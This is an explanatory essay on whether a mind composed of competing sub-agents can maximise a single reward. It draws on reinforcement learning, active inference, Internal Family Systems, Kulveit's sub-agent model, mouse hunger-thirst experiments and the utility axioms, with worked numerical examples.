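# Whether a mind made of competing sub-agents can maximise one reward, and how control passes between its parts

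## What are sub-agents, and what would one greatest reward mean?

Some theories describe a mind as a collection of parts with separate aims, which take turns controlling behaviour or share control of it. Psychotherapists have used the idea to understand clients who feel torn, and computer scientists have used it to explain how intelligence could arise from simple processes. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn to act from rewards, usually models a single agent that tries to make one number as large as possible. If a mind consists of parts with conflicting aims, it is not obvious that the whole maximises any one number.

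An animal that is both hungry and thirsty is a concrete example of the problem. Aristotle asked whether such a person, midway between food and drink, would stay stuck there. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey and called the puzzle Buridan's ass. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, recreated the puzzle with mice kept short of both food and water. They held each mouse's head still and placed two spouts within equal reach, one for water and one for salted liquid food. An odour signalled that a reward was available, and the direction of the mouse's first lick determined which one it got.

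The mice did not get stuck. They ate for a run of trials, switched abruptly, and then drank for a run. This pattern did not match any of the simple strategies the researchers had considered, such as satisfying one need completely before turning to the other, always serving the larger need, or choosing at random. When the two needs were roughly equal, a mouse repeated its previous choice more than 90% of the time, and that choice predicted the next one better than the sizes of the needs did. Whether a hunger part and a thirst part were literally taking turns depends on what a "part" is.

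### From subroutines to inner persons

In the broadest sense, a *sub-unit* is any part of a mind that can take or share control of behaviour. A *sub-agent* is a part that has its own aim and influences what the whole mind does. Writers disagree widely about how much of a mind a sub-agent contains.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, made his sub-agents very simple. In the *Prologue* to his book *The Society of Mind*, he describes agents that can each do only some simple thing "that needs no mind or thought at all". Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, compares one of these agents with a subroutine, a small piece of a larger computer program. The most common kind, which Minsky called a K-line, only switches on a particular set of other agents. The theory grew partly out of a robot that Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students built at MIT in the late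 1960s. It used cameras to look at structures of children's blocks and a mechanical hand to copy them. No single method of seeing worked well by itself, and the robot needed hundreds of little programs with names like Move, See and Grasp. Minsky also had a philosophical reason for keeping the agents simple. He argues in *The Agents of the Mind* that an explanation of the mind is circular if the parts it relies on have thoughts and feelings themselves.

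In Internal Family Systems, a psychotherapy that Richard Schwartz developed out of family therapy, a sub-agent is almost a whole person. Schwartz and Sweezy (2020), in *The Origins of Internal Family Systems Therapy*, describe a client with bulimia, Quinn, who could pick out four regular voices in her head: a harsh critic, a defender that blamed her parents or the illness, a hopeless one, and one that "took over" and made her binge. Each had its own temperament, desires and way of speaking. Another client, Cora, asked a pessimistic part why it kept insisting that she was hopeless, and reported that it did not want her to take risks and get hurt. Kseib (2021), in *These parts will fight to the end to protect you*, quotes Schwartz calling such parts "internal sub-personalities" and reports his admission that some people still find the idea of little inner beings hard to accept.

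The evidence for these inner persons consists largely of what clients report when a therapist asks them to consult or speak for a part. Such requests invite clients to answer in character, so the reports show that people can readily describe their conflicts this way, but not that anything so person-like exists between the conversations. Some work in the same tradition does not depend on inner persons. *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems* treats parts as self-organising patterns of emotion, belief and behaviour, and *When the clinician becomes the manager* bases its argument on conflicting motives, whether or not literal subpersonalities lie behind them.

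Kulveit (2018), in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, objects that sub-personalities explain humans as compositions of humans, while Minsky's agents often seem about as complex as a logic gate. He suggests sub-agents of intermediate complexity. Each predicts a desirable state for some variable, such as hunger or social status, and prompts action when the world falls short of it.

*Decomposing Agency* acknowledges that there is no agreed formal definition of an agent, but it offers a working test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which a thing is an agent if treating it as having beliefs and desires makes it easier to predict. A K-line fails this test because anyone who knows which agents it switches on already knows what it will do, and saying that it "wants" to switch them on adds nothing to the prediction. A hunger unit might pass. Suppose someone blocks the usual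 path to food and the unit starts driving the animal along a different path. We could predict this detour by assuming that the unit wants the animal fed, but not from a list of the movements it used to trigger.

On this test, a sub-agent must be able to push towards some state of affairs by more than one route, and must have enough influence to change what the whole animal does. Influence is easier to check. Richman and colleagues used light to activate thirst-sensing neurons in two mice that were hungry but not thirsty. The mice sometimes switched to water, and their water choices persisted for at least ten seconds after the light went off. Those neurons clearly influence the animal, but the experiment doesn't show whether they pursue anything flexibly or merely set off a pursuit that the rest of the brain carries out. Dennett's test also gives different answers at different scales. Minsky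 used the word *agency* for a society of agents that work together, and an agency can look like a single agent to anyone who ignores its parts.

### Reward, return and value

A *reward* is a number, received at each moment, that marks how good that moment was. For the mouse, let it be 1 for a mouthful that relieves a need and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each situation, for example "drink until the thirst is gone, then eat". The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later ones counting for less. A *discount factor*, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less: each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by γ. If rₜ is the reward at step t, the return is

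G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Because chance affects what happens, the same policy can lead to different returns. Its *expected* return is the average return over the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the goal of reinforcement learning as finding a policy that maximises this expected return.

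The discount keeps the sum finite. If no reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …, the return an animal would get from receiving the top reward at every step forever. Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1 − γ). The maximum return is therefore 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. If γ equals 1, an endless run of rewards can add up to infinity, which is why *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires both bounded rewards and a γ below 1.

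The same factor determines how far ahead rewards still matter. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an effective horizon as the number of steps that hold all but a small chosen share of the total weight. For a share of 1%, the horizon is 44 steps when γ is 0.9 and 459 when γ is 0.99. A return of 8 is therefore close to perfect for one animal and poor for another that looks further ahead. Some authors remove this difference in scale by multiplying every return by (1 − γ), as *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) does, so that rewards of at most 1 give a return of at most 1 whatever the discount.

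The best achievable return may be lower than the ceiling of 10. If the spouts deliver a reward only on every second step, starting with the first, a mouse with γ = 0.9 can collect at most 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3. A policy's *value function* gives the return expected from each situation, or from each action in it, when the animal follows that policy. Every policy has one, including a policy of ignoring both spouts. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) notes that control theorists use the term more narrowly, for the best achievable total alone, which in reinforcement learning is called the *optimal* value function. To "maximise a value function" is shorthand for finding a policy whose expected return is at least as high as any other policy's.

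Decision theorists more often speak of a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Unlike reward, which arrives moment by moment, utility can belong to a whole course of events, such as a day on which the animal ate late but never went thirsty.

### What the question could mean

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one received signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what would have to be true of goals for the hypothesis to hold. The hypothesis has at least three readings when applied to a mind with many parts, and evidence for one may not support another.

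The claim that a mind maximises one reward can be purely descriptive, meaning that some reward exists for which the whole mind's choices are the ones a maximiser would make. Bowling and colleagues formalise the hypothesis in this spirit: a reward expresses a goal if both rank every pair of policies the same way. This implies nothing about what goes on inside the mind. Such a description can also be too easy to construct. Take a mouse that follows any fixed rule, and define a reward of 1 for whatever the rule dictates and 0 for everything else. The mouse is now a perfect maximiser, but we have learned nothing about it. Bowling and colleagues have a similar worry about defining goals by behaviour, because intelligence would then be only carrying out a policy or restating it in another form. The descriptive claim has content only if the reward depends on a more limited set of things, such as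 food, water and the state of the body, and also predicts choices that weren't used to construct it.

A neuroscientist is more likely to ask whether some process in the brain puts food and water on a common scale and compares them. A good description of behaviour does not settle this. A biologist could score a mouse's behaviour by the number of offspring it leads to, and the score might fit well even though the mouse never computes it. The model that Richman and colleagues built for their mice also does not use a sum of future rewards. It has a single need state that drifts, with random jolts, across a landscape of hills and valleys whose shape changes, and in simulation it successfully predicted the animals' behaviour. Conversely, a brain might compute one value for everything but act on it so erratically that no reward fits its choices.

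The greatest reward could also mean an outcome that the whole mind ranks at least as high as every other, which presupposes that the whole mind has a ranking. Quinn longed for a loving relationship, but as soon as a man came close she felt sure that he was dangerous, and it is unclear which of these reflects her own ranking. Internal Family Systems answers this by positing a Self that is none of the parts and can lead them, but *When the clinician becomes the manager* concedes that this claim is debatable and closer to contemplative traditions than to mainstream cognitive science. Without a Self, the whole mind's ranking has to come from how the parts interact. Kulveit suspects that a utility function often fits the individual parts better than the mind they make up.

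### Greatest and maximal

The "best" option can mean a *greatest* one, which is at least as good as every other option, or a *maximal* one, which no other option beats. The two can differ when a ranking leaves some pairs of options unranked. This can happen with just three options, such as when the mouse can drink, eat or rest.

Suppose first that the mouse prefers drinking to eating, and either of them to resting. Every pair has a ranking and the rankings are consistent, so drinking is greatest, and also maximal. If drinking and eating tied, both would be greatest, and the mouse could pick either without loss.

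Now suppose the mouse prefers both drinking and eating to resting, but does not rank them against each other. Both are maximal, because the mouse prefers nothing to either of them. Neither is greatest, because a greatest option must be at least as good as every other, and the mouse makes no such judgement between drinking and eating. This differs from a tie. Bowling and colleagues contrast someone who would be equally satisfied with an apple or a banana with someone who has no preference at all between virtues such as justice and mercy. Adding a slice of apple to the apple would break the tie, whereas two unranked options can stay unranked after one improves slightly. It is hard to tell which case holds from a record of the mouse's licks, because a mouse that cannot rank food against water still has to lick one spout or go without.

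Finally, suppose drinking beats eating, eating beats resting, and resting beats drinking. Each option loses to another, so none is maximal or greatest. Bowling and colleagues rule out such cycles because, they argue, no coherent goal can contain one, although people's actual choices sometimes do.

If a single number ranks a finite set of options, at least one option has the highest number and is therefore greatest. But there can be a greatest option even when no single number can represent the preferences. Suppose the mouse that cannot rank drinking against eating has a fourth option, doing both at once, which it prefers to all the others. That option is greatest, but a single number still cannot represent the mouse's preferences, because any numbers given to drinking and eating would rank one above the other or make them equal. The apparatus of Richman and colleagues ruled out the fourth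 option by giving only one reward per trial. Without that option, the mouse has no greatest option and still cannot rank drinking against eating.

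## How could predictive sub-units produce wants and actions?

Predictive processing is a theory of perception in which the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and works mainly on the differences between its predictions and the actual input. Active inference extends the theory to action by proposing that an organism can also remove a difference by changing the world until the prediction comes true. If both theories are right, a sub-unit needs no separate store of desires, because a prediction that it never revises can function as a want.

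### Predictions, errors and precision

According to predictive processing, much of the signalling in the brain runs from higher layers down to lower ones. An older account of vision describes signals travelling up from the eye through successive layers, which turn them into more and more abstract descriptions. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) describes layered models in which each layer predicts the level below it. When someone looks at a laptop, a high layer may represent the laptop and a lower one its edges and colours, while the lowest predicts how strongly each light receptor in the eye will respond. The signal that travels back up is the *prediction error*, the gap between what a layer predicted and what it then received. If an error persists, the higher layers revise their predictions.

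Some errors count for more than others. A shape glimpsed at dusk should change a person's mind less than the same shape at noon, and the theory captures this with *precision*, the confidence given to a prediction or signal. Suppose the brain predicts a value m for how well fed the body is, on a scale from 0 to 10, while the senses report y. Let w₁ be the precision of the report and w₂ the precision of the prediction. The best estimate x is the one that makes the total weighted error as small as possible:

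w₁(y − x)² + w₂(m − x)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = (w₁y + w₂m)/(w₁ + w₂), an average weighted by precision. If the prediction is 8, the report is 4 and the two precisions are equal, the estimate is 6. Tripling the report's precision lowers the estimate to 5, and tripling the prediction's precision instead raises it to 7. In some theories, precision also determines which unit controls behaviour.

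### Making a prediction true

The total error also falls if y moves towards m, which requires action. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems composed of humans and AIs, gave the example of a cup of tea. A brain that predicts a cup in the hand but finds the hand empty could drop the prediction, or it could work out what the muscles would most probably be doing now if the hand were going to hold a cup in a few seconds. The upper layers give a rough answer and the lower layers fill in the details, down to individual muscle fibres. A fibre that has contracted to 0.6 when the predicted value is 0.75 removes the error by contracting further.

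Filan doubted that perception and action could be so alike, because beliefs are supposed to change to fit the world, whereas desires are supposed to make us change the world. Someone who predicts seeing their hand around a cup could also remove the prediction error by looking at a photograph of that scene. Kulveit said the difference lies at the edge of the body, where a muscle can change the quantity it signals but a light receptor can't. He added that a still photograph would rarely fool someone with a good model of the world, although a better illusion can. In the rubber-hand experiments, an assistant strokes a visible rubber hand and the person's hidden real hand at the same time. People start to treat the rubber hand as their own and react when someone attacks it with a knife. In Kulveit's view, most neuroscientists now accept the predictive account of perception, but its extension to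 action remains controversial.

Reducing prediction errors does not by itself make an organism look for food. Kulveit pointed out that a system that did only this would explore a little and then try to make its surroundings more predictable. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who started active inference, and others therefore give the organism some predictions that never update, which they call fixed priors. For example, if body temperature drops, the brain cannot remove the error by learning to expect a colder body, so the error persists until the organism warms up. Learned predictions can then become goals too. Someone who has learned that they usually wear a sweater in cold weather will predict wearing one outdoors, so they will pick it up on the way out. This would explain how genes could shape a person's choice of career even though they cannot specify one.

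However, fixing a prediction does not by itself produce a plan. In the formula above, as the precision of the prediction grows without limit, the estimate x approaches 8 regardless of sensory input, so a starving animal would believe it was well fed. Active inference needs some way to separate what the organism believes about its present state from what it prefers to observe.

Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, explain how a common version of the theory does this. Perception reduces a quantity called *free energy*, which is the sum of two terms. One is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability of what the organism senses. The other measures how far the organism's belief is from the belief it would reach by perfect reasoning. Because the second term is never negative, free energy is never less than surprise, and the organism can reduce it even when it can't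 calculate surprise directly. For action, the organism forecasts the observations o that each plan would bring and chooses the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*:

G(plan) = −(expected information gain) − (expected value of ln p(o))

Here p(o) is a *preference prior*, a usually fixed distribution that gives high probability to the observations the organism prefers. The animal doesn't use this distribution to estimate whether it is currently fed, so a starving animal can know that it is starving and still "expect" to be full. Van Lieshout, Zhang and colleagues also separate the information term from the preference term to explain motivation, calling the first intrinsic value and the second extrinsic value.

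### Hunger and status in a meeting

A person sits in a long meeting at lunchtime. One unit tracks how well fed the person is and always predicts 8 out of 10. Another tracks the person's standing with colleagues and always predicts 7. The person can leave for lunch, which would look rude, or stay.

| Plan | Fed (prediction 8) | Standing (prediction 7) | Hunger error squared | Status error squared |
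|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave for lunch | 8 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Stay | 3 | 7 | 25 | 0 |

If each preference prior is a bell curve centred on its unit's fixed prediction, ln p(o) is a constant minus half the squared error times the precision. If the person also knows how each plan would turn out, neither plan brings any information. Leaving then carries a penalty of 9 times the status unit's precision, and staying carries a penalty of 25 times the hunger unit's precision. With equal precisions, the person leaves. If the status unit's precision is four times the hunger unit's, the penalties are 36 for leaving and 25 for staying, so the person stays. The choice changes from leaving to staying when the ratio of the status unit's precision to the hunger unit's passes 25/9, or about 2.8.

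The winning plan then becomes a set of predictions for the layers below. The prediction of sitting in the canteen leads to a prediction of walking to the door, which leads to predictions about the legs. The two units can also work at different levels of the hierarchy. Hunger depends largely on signals from the body, whereas status depends on what colleagues think, and estimating that takes a model of other people.

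As long as the two precisions stay fixed, this person maximises one utility function, which is minus the weighted sum of the squared errors. The sub-units want different things, but the sum ranks every option on one scale. If a manager walks in and the status unit's precision jumps, that function no longer describes the person's choices, although a larger one that includes the manager's presence might.

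### Kulveit's model

Adding the errors assumes that something in the brain collects and sums them. The model in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* doesn't need that assumption. Kulveit starts from an ordinary predictive hierarchy and supposes that evolution inserted some goal-directed sub-programs into it, each predicting a desirable state of one variable. Because the sub-programs sit inside the hierarchy and don't deal with the world directly, each one's goal involves an abstract variable that the hierarchy computes, not a person or an object. The sub-programs can all compete with one another, and some may have enough computing power to model their rivals. Kulveit expects the result to be a "game theoretical mess".

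When a reader challenged the model in the comments, Kulveit broke it into separate claims and gave a probability for each. He gave 0.95 to predictive processing as an account of perception and 0.6 to active inference as a basic design mechanism of the brain. He gave 0.8 to the hypothesis that links this machinery to theories of sub-agents, citing psychotherapy, meditation and the way people seem to "defect against themselves". He gave only 0.1 to the claim that Friston's explanation of where goals come from is complete.

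Kulveit's 0.8 for the sub-agent hypothesis is puzzling, because if the hypothesis required active inference, it could not be more probable than active inference itself, which he put at 0.6. He may have been assuming that the earlier claims hold when he gave the 0.8, or he may think that sub-agents could compete inside a predictive brain even if active inference, the most disputed part of the theory, is wrong. He also guessed that a strict follower of predictive processing would regard the sub-agents as competing predictive models and see nothing new in them.

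His argument that such a mind need not maximise anything relies on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose that in the meeting each unit can push for its own plan or give way. If both give way, the person quietly eats a sandwich at the table, which is worth 3 to each unit. If only one pushes, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both push, the person stays but fidgets and watches the clock, which is worth 1 to each. Pushing is better for a unit whatever the other does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Both therefore push and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had given way.

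A whole mind whose utility rose whenever both units did better would never choose the fidgeting. Over many meetings, the units might switch between cooperation and retaliation, so that the person eats at the table one day and fidgets the next in identical circumstances. Kulveit concludes that these choices, if treated as those of one agent, do not reflect well-behaved preferences and in general do not maximise any utility function.

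That conclusion needs a restriction, because a function that rewards whatever happened fits any sequence. Kulveit's argument works against functions that score each meeting separately, rank some outcomes strictly above others, and respect what both units want. Those are the functions from which we could learn something about the person.

Kulveit expects people to come close to maximising a utility function when one sub-agent is mainly in control and the decision doesn't involve much complicated modelling. This is why people may look consistent in experiments on narrow choices. He also expects it when sub-agents bargain, trade or combine their preferences, though the combined function may not last. He expects the largest departures when sub-agents get stuck in a bad equilibrium, like the two units that both push. He contrasts someone exchanging stocks for money with someone weighing money,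 free time and friendship against one another. He says many people will trade those last three at very different rates in different situations.

Kulveit wrote for researchers who hope that AI systems can learn what people value by observing or questioning them. He infers that such a system could not cleanly separate a person's wants from their beliefs, because both affect behaviour through the same predictions. Someone who strongly predicts failure may act in ways that cause it, and an observer could mistake this for a wish to fail. Carefully chosen questions could also give one sub-agent more influence than another.

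### Does the framework predict anything new?

The commenter who challenged Kulveit agreed that inferring people's values is hard but denied that active inference gives a new reason to think so. There are several ways to extend predictive processing to action, and at least one reproduces expected-utility planning exactly, so choosing between the two would be a matter of theoretical taste.

The formula for expected free energy shows how this can happen. Any utility function u(o) can be turned into a preference prior by setting p(o) = e^u(o)/Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then ln p(o) = u(o) − ln Z. Since ln Z is the same for every plan, it cannot affect the choice. If no plan offers any information, the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected utility. The simulated agents of Waade and colleagues come close to this case because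 they already have accurate beliefs about their surroundings. Their choices depend only on their preferences and some randomness in selecting the action.

Because of the information term, an organism that follows the formula will sometimes give up food to learn something, even if the knowledge never helps it to eat. But designers of reinforcement-learning systems often add a similar bonus for curiosity, so finding a curious animal would not favour active inference over its rivals. The same critic thought that active inference handles curiosity badly, because its advocates usually expect organisms to prefer the familiar. The critic cited Ring and Orseau's comparison of an artificial agent that seeks surprises with one that seeks accurate predictions, and found the first more human. This objection is weaker against the version with an information term, which rewards some exploration.

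Kulveit's boldest prediction was that people will tend to act in ways that prove their own models right, even when this does them real harm. The critic offered another explanation, that social creatures benefit from appearing to have been right and the habit could persist when nobody is watching. The critic therefore suggested testing animals that are not social. An animal might push an object towards a target while receiving false information about where the object is, which the experimenter then suddenly corrects. An animal that mainly wants its predictions to come true should first move the object to where it had believed it was, whereas one that mainly wants to complete the task should head for the target from the object's real position.

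Even a clear result could be disputed, as the critic admitted. The animal might return to the old position because it knows a reliable route from there, and a planner that maximises expected utility could do the same. In another version of the experiment, the animal raises a paw as high as it can while the feedback understates its success. Once the feedback is corrected, the animal might relax only because extra effort now seems less worthwhile. The experiment would also test only Kulveit's preferred version of active inference, since other versions predict no return.

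### Do the sub-agents explain anything?

Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency*, a written dialogue with the AI model Claude, asks for a mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents. When a reader asked why he was working on this, Kulveit answered that he expects the first AI with general abilities to be composite in much the same way as a human mind. The reader replied that a collection of agents is a very poor model of a single human mind. The reader thought the idea appeals more to computer scientists than to neuroscientists, and that although one can describe a mind this way, doing so is not very useful.

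Kulveit had already argued that the theory would help specify how a system's values ought to change over time, and he expects a mathematical specification to hold up better than a verbal one as systems become more intelligent. He also pointed out that the whole need not be more powerful than its parts. A university's tea appreciation society, for example, has some agency, but not much. These points defend the theory as a tool for design, but the critic's complaint was about explaining minds. The better answer is the 2018 prediction that people will be consistent within one domain and inconsistent between domains that engage different sub-agents. A single agent with one fixed utility function would not show this pattern, but a single agent with limited computing power might, and Kulveit himself thinks limits on computation cause most human biases.

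Kulveit wants the theory to describe wholes and parts with the same kind of mathematical object. Theories of voting usually don't do this, because they take agents as inputs and produce something else, such as a contract. He is drawn to active inference because it expresses everything as roughly one type of thing, a belief. Two papers from 2025 describe attempts to build wholes on that basis.

### Pooling the predictions

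In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and assume that it acts by drawing an outcome from that distribution. An outcome's worth to the agent is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it, so the agent favours more probable outcomes. Several agents can form a larger one by pooling their distributions into a single distribution. A member benefits if outcomes drawn from the pooled distribution would be worth more to it, on average, than outcomes drawn from its own.

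The answer depends on how the agents pool their probabilities. A *linear* pool averages them. A *logarithmic* pool raises each probability to the power of its agent's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the products to add up to 1. The example below shows how the two units in the meeting would combine, using made-up numbers and equal weights.

| | Leave for lunch | Stay without eating | Eat at the table |
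|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger unit | 8% | 2% | 90% |
| Status unit | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| Linear pool | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Logarithmic pool | 4.1% | 4.1% | 91.8% |

On its own, each unit has an average worth of −0.375. For both units, the linear pool lowers this to −0.417 and the logarithmic pool raises it to −0.360. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the units' probabilities, which reduces the share of any outcome to which either unit gives a low probability and increases the share of the sandwich, which both favour. This only works if the units agree strongly. If each unit gave 45% to its own plan, 5% to the other's and only 50% to the sandwich, logarithmic pooling would lower each unit's average from −0.86 to −1.14.

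Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool can never benefit some members without harming another. Logarithmic pooling can benefit every member when there are three or more outcomes, but not when there are two. With two outcomes, the pool of two different agents always lies between them, so it gives at least one member's favoured outcome less probability than that member does. A compromise that benefits both needs a third outcome, such as the sandwich. Even with many outcomes, some sets of agents have no choice of weights that benefits every member.

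The gain in the example comes from assuming that agents draw their outcomes at random. Acting alone, the hunger unit misses its favourite outcome one time in ten, and pooling makes this slightly less common. A unit that always chose its favourite would eat at the table every time, so pooling could not improve its result.

This framework also gives the whole a utility function from the start. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, so the pool's utility is the weighted sum of its members' utilities, up to a constant. Kulveit's prisoner's dilemma cannot arise, because the members do not choose moves against each other. Lee and colleagues adopt the rule because economists commonly add up utilities and it suits the way neural networks are trained. They do not show that competing sub-units would settle on it.

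Lee and colleagues also prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as the logarithmic pool of as many different sub-agents as one likes. Decomposing a mind this way is therefore no evidence that it has those parts, and they accept that the components need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a network. An agent can also gain from joining a pool while one of its own sub-agents loses.

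If one component gains weight while the behaviour of the whole stays almost the same, at least one component that opposes it must also gain weight, unless components that point in a similar direction lose weight. The main application of this result is to language models, but it has a counterpart in people. Strengthening a person's polite side without changing how the person acts would mean strengthening a rude side to offset it.

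### When a group acts as one agent

The first critic also used Friston's theory to argue against Kulveit's conclusion. As the critic understood it, Friston holds that lumps of matter will, under very general conditions, come to behave as agents that minimise free energy. If so, a collection of sub-agents should be able to do the same. The theory requires the collection to have a *Markov blanket*, a boundary of sensing and acting parts through which the inside and the outside affect each other.

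*Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022) showed that when agents are designed in a particular way, their collective behaviour exactly matches that of a spin glass, a physicist's model of many small magnets that influence one another. This behaviour amounts to a form of probabilistic inference by the group, but simple changes to the agents or their interactions break the match. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) modelled a whole school of fish as forming a belief about how darkness varies nearby, and hypothesised that the school's collective dynamics carry out the inference.

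Waade and colleagues simulated a group to study what kind of agent it becomes. The group chose among three slot-machine arms, which paid out the generally preferred result with probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. One member copied each result to the others. Between 4 and 100 internal agents, all using active inference, then voted for an arm, and a final member turned the votes into the group's choice. The researchers treated the group as a single subject and fitted an active-inference model to its behaviour to estimate its *action precision*, which is how reliably it chose the option it rated best.

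When the members were identical and each arm's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the votes, the group had the same action precision as its members. When the members' precisions differed, the group's precision rose with their average, but less than proportionally. When the group always chose the arm with the most votes, it was much more reliable than its members, and this advantage increased with group size because individual mistakes cancelled out. When the members had different preferences, their votes conflicted and the group's action precision fell sharply.

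These groups have a boundary because the researchers built it by hand. The researchers also chose a voting rule, whereas Kulveit's sub-agents have to settle control among themselves. Within those limits, the last experiment shows how a divided mind could be mistaken for a single careless one. The fit estimated only action precision, so disagreement among the members could appear only as noise. Waade and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that an agent with no preferences behaves just like one with very low action precision.

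The order of the choices might distinguish these cases. Richman and colleagues' hungry and thirsty mice ate and drank in long runs. A model that treated their divided choices as independent random errors would predict the overall proportions but not these runs.

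## When can several needs be written as one reward?

Separate needs, such as hunger and thirst, can be combined into a single reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) show how in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. An animal's body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar close to ideal values, called *set points*. Keramati and Gutkin treat each quantity as one dimension of a space, so the body's condition is a single point in that space. The animal's *drive* is the distance from that point to the point where every quantity is at its set point, and the reward for an outcome is how much it reduces the drive.

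### One distance for all needs

Suppose a mouse is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its drive, measured as the straight-line distance from having no shortage, is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Drinking until the thirst is gone leaves a drive of 3, so it earns a reward of 2. Eating until the hunger is gone leaves a drive of 4 and earns only 1. A mouse that compares these two rewards will drink first.

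If the mouse drinks and then eats, it earns 2 and then 3, for a total of 5. In the opposite order it earns 1 and then 4, which also makes 5. The order matters only if the mouse discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, drinking first gives a return of 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7, and eating first gives 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6.

The same holds for longer sequences. If Dₜ is the drive at step t, the reward at that step is Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁. As long as the drive stays bounded and γ is below 1, the return is

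Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change its starting drive D₀, so it can raise its return only by lowering the discounted sum of its later drives. The policy that collects the most reward therefore keeps the body closest to its set points. Without discounting (γ = 1), the rewards add up to the first drive minus the last. An animal could then come close to death without reducing its total reward, provided it recovered later. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to stay healthy. That conclusion depends on treating reward as a change in drive. If the animal instead received a penalty equal to its current drive at every moment, it would have a reason to recover quickly even without discounting.

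In this model, each need affects the reward for satisfying the others. Satisfying a hunger of 3 gives a reward of 3 if the mouse isn't thirsty, 1 if its thirst is 4, and only about 0.4 if its thirst is 10. This matches evidence that animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus, and that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. A hunger unit therefore could not calculate the reward for a meal from hunger alone. The mouse has one reward, but it is not the sum of a food reward and a water reward.

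The general formula for the drive is

D = (Σ |set point − current value|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Setting both n and m to 2 gives straight-line distance. If m is 1, the needs add up without affecting each other, as the squared errors did for the person choosing between lunch and status in a meeting. Keramati and Gutkin use values with n > m > 1, which also make food more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

An animal rewarded for reducing drive can, unlike a thermostat, learn to act before a need arises. Each day, animals in one experiment received a distinctive cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this in a simulation where an agent could either warm itself at the cue or do nothing. It learned to warm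 itself, because a small deviation from normal temperature at the cue prevented a larger one after the ethanol.

### The conditions for one reward

This construction works because it expresses every need as a distance in the same space. Sutton's reward hypothesis is a claim about all goals, and Bowling and colleagues identify exactly which goals it holds for.

A *history* is a sequence of observations and actions, such as everything an animal sees and does in a day. A goal can be defined as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles that lead to different histories with known probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a utility function can represent such preferences, with each gamble valued at the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes, if and only if the preferences satisfy four axioms. A mind with conflicting parts could violate any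 of these axioms.

*Completeness* requires a ranking of every pair of options, although ties are allowed. Suppose a mind counts one option as at least as good as another only when its hunger unit and its thirst unit agree that it is. When the units disagree, the mind has no ranking of the two options, so it violates completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that if the reward hypothesis is true, a reward cannot encode goals that involve incomparable options or values without a common measure.

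*Transitivity* requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This can fail when different parts decide different comparisons. If thirst, hunger and tiredness each decide one, the mouse can end up with the cycle of drinking, eating and resting described earlier.

*Independence* requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. In Bowling and colleagues' example, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate. A mind that tries to treat its parts fairly may break this rule. It might be indifferent between eating and drinking but prefer a coin toss between them to either one, because the toss gives both parts an equal chance. Independence requires that if eating and drinking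 tie, a coin toss between them ties with both.

*Continuity* rules out absolute priorities. It requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A is a safe feast, B is a safe snack and C is getting caught by a predator. If a fearful part of the mind vetoes any feast that carries the slightest risk of getting caught, then no gamble between the feast and getting caught is exactly as good as the snack.

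These four axioms give each history a utility. Bowling and colleagues show that we can then define the reward for each new step as the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far. The rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but calculating them may require a memory of everything that has happened. For a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest observation and action, the preferences must also satisfy *temporal γ-indifference*.

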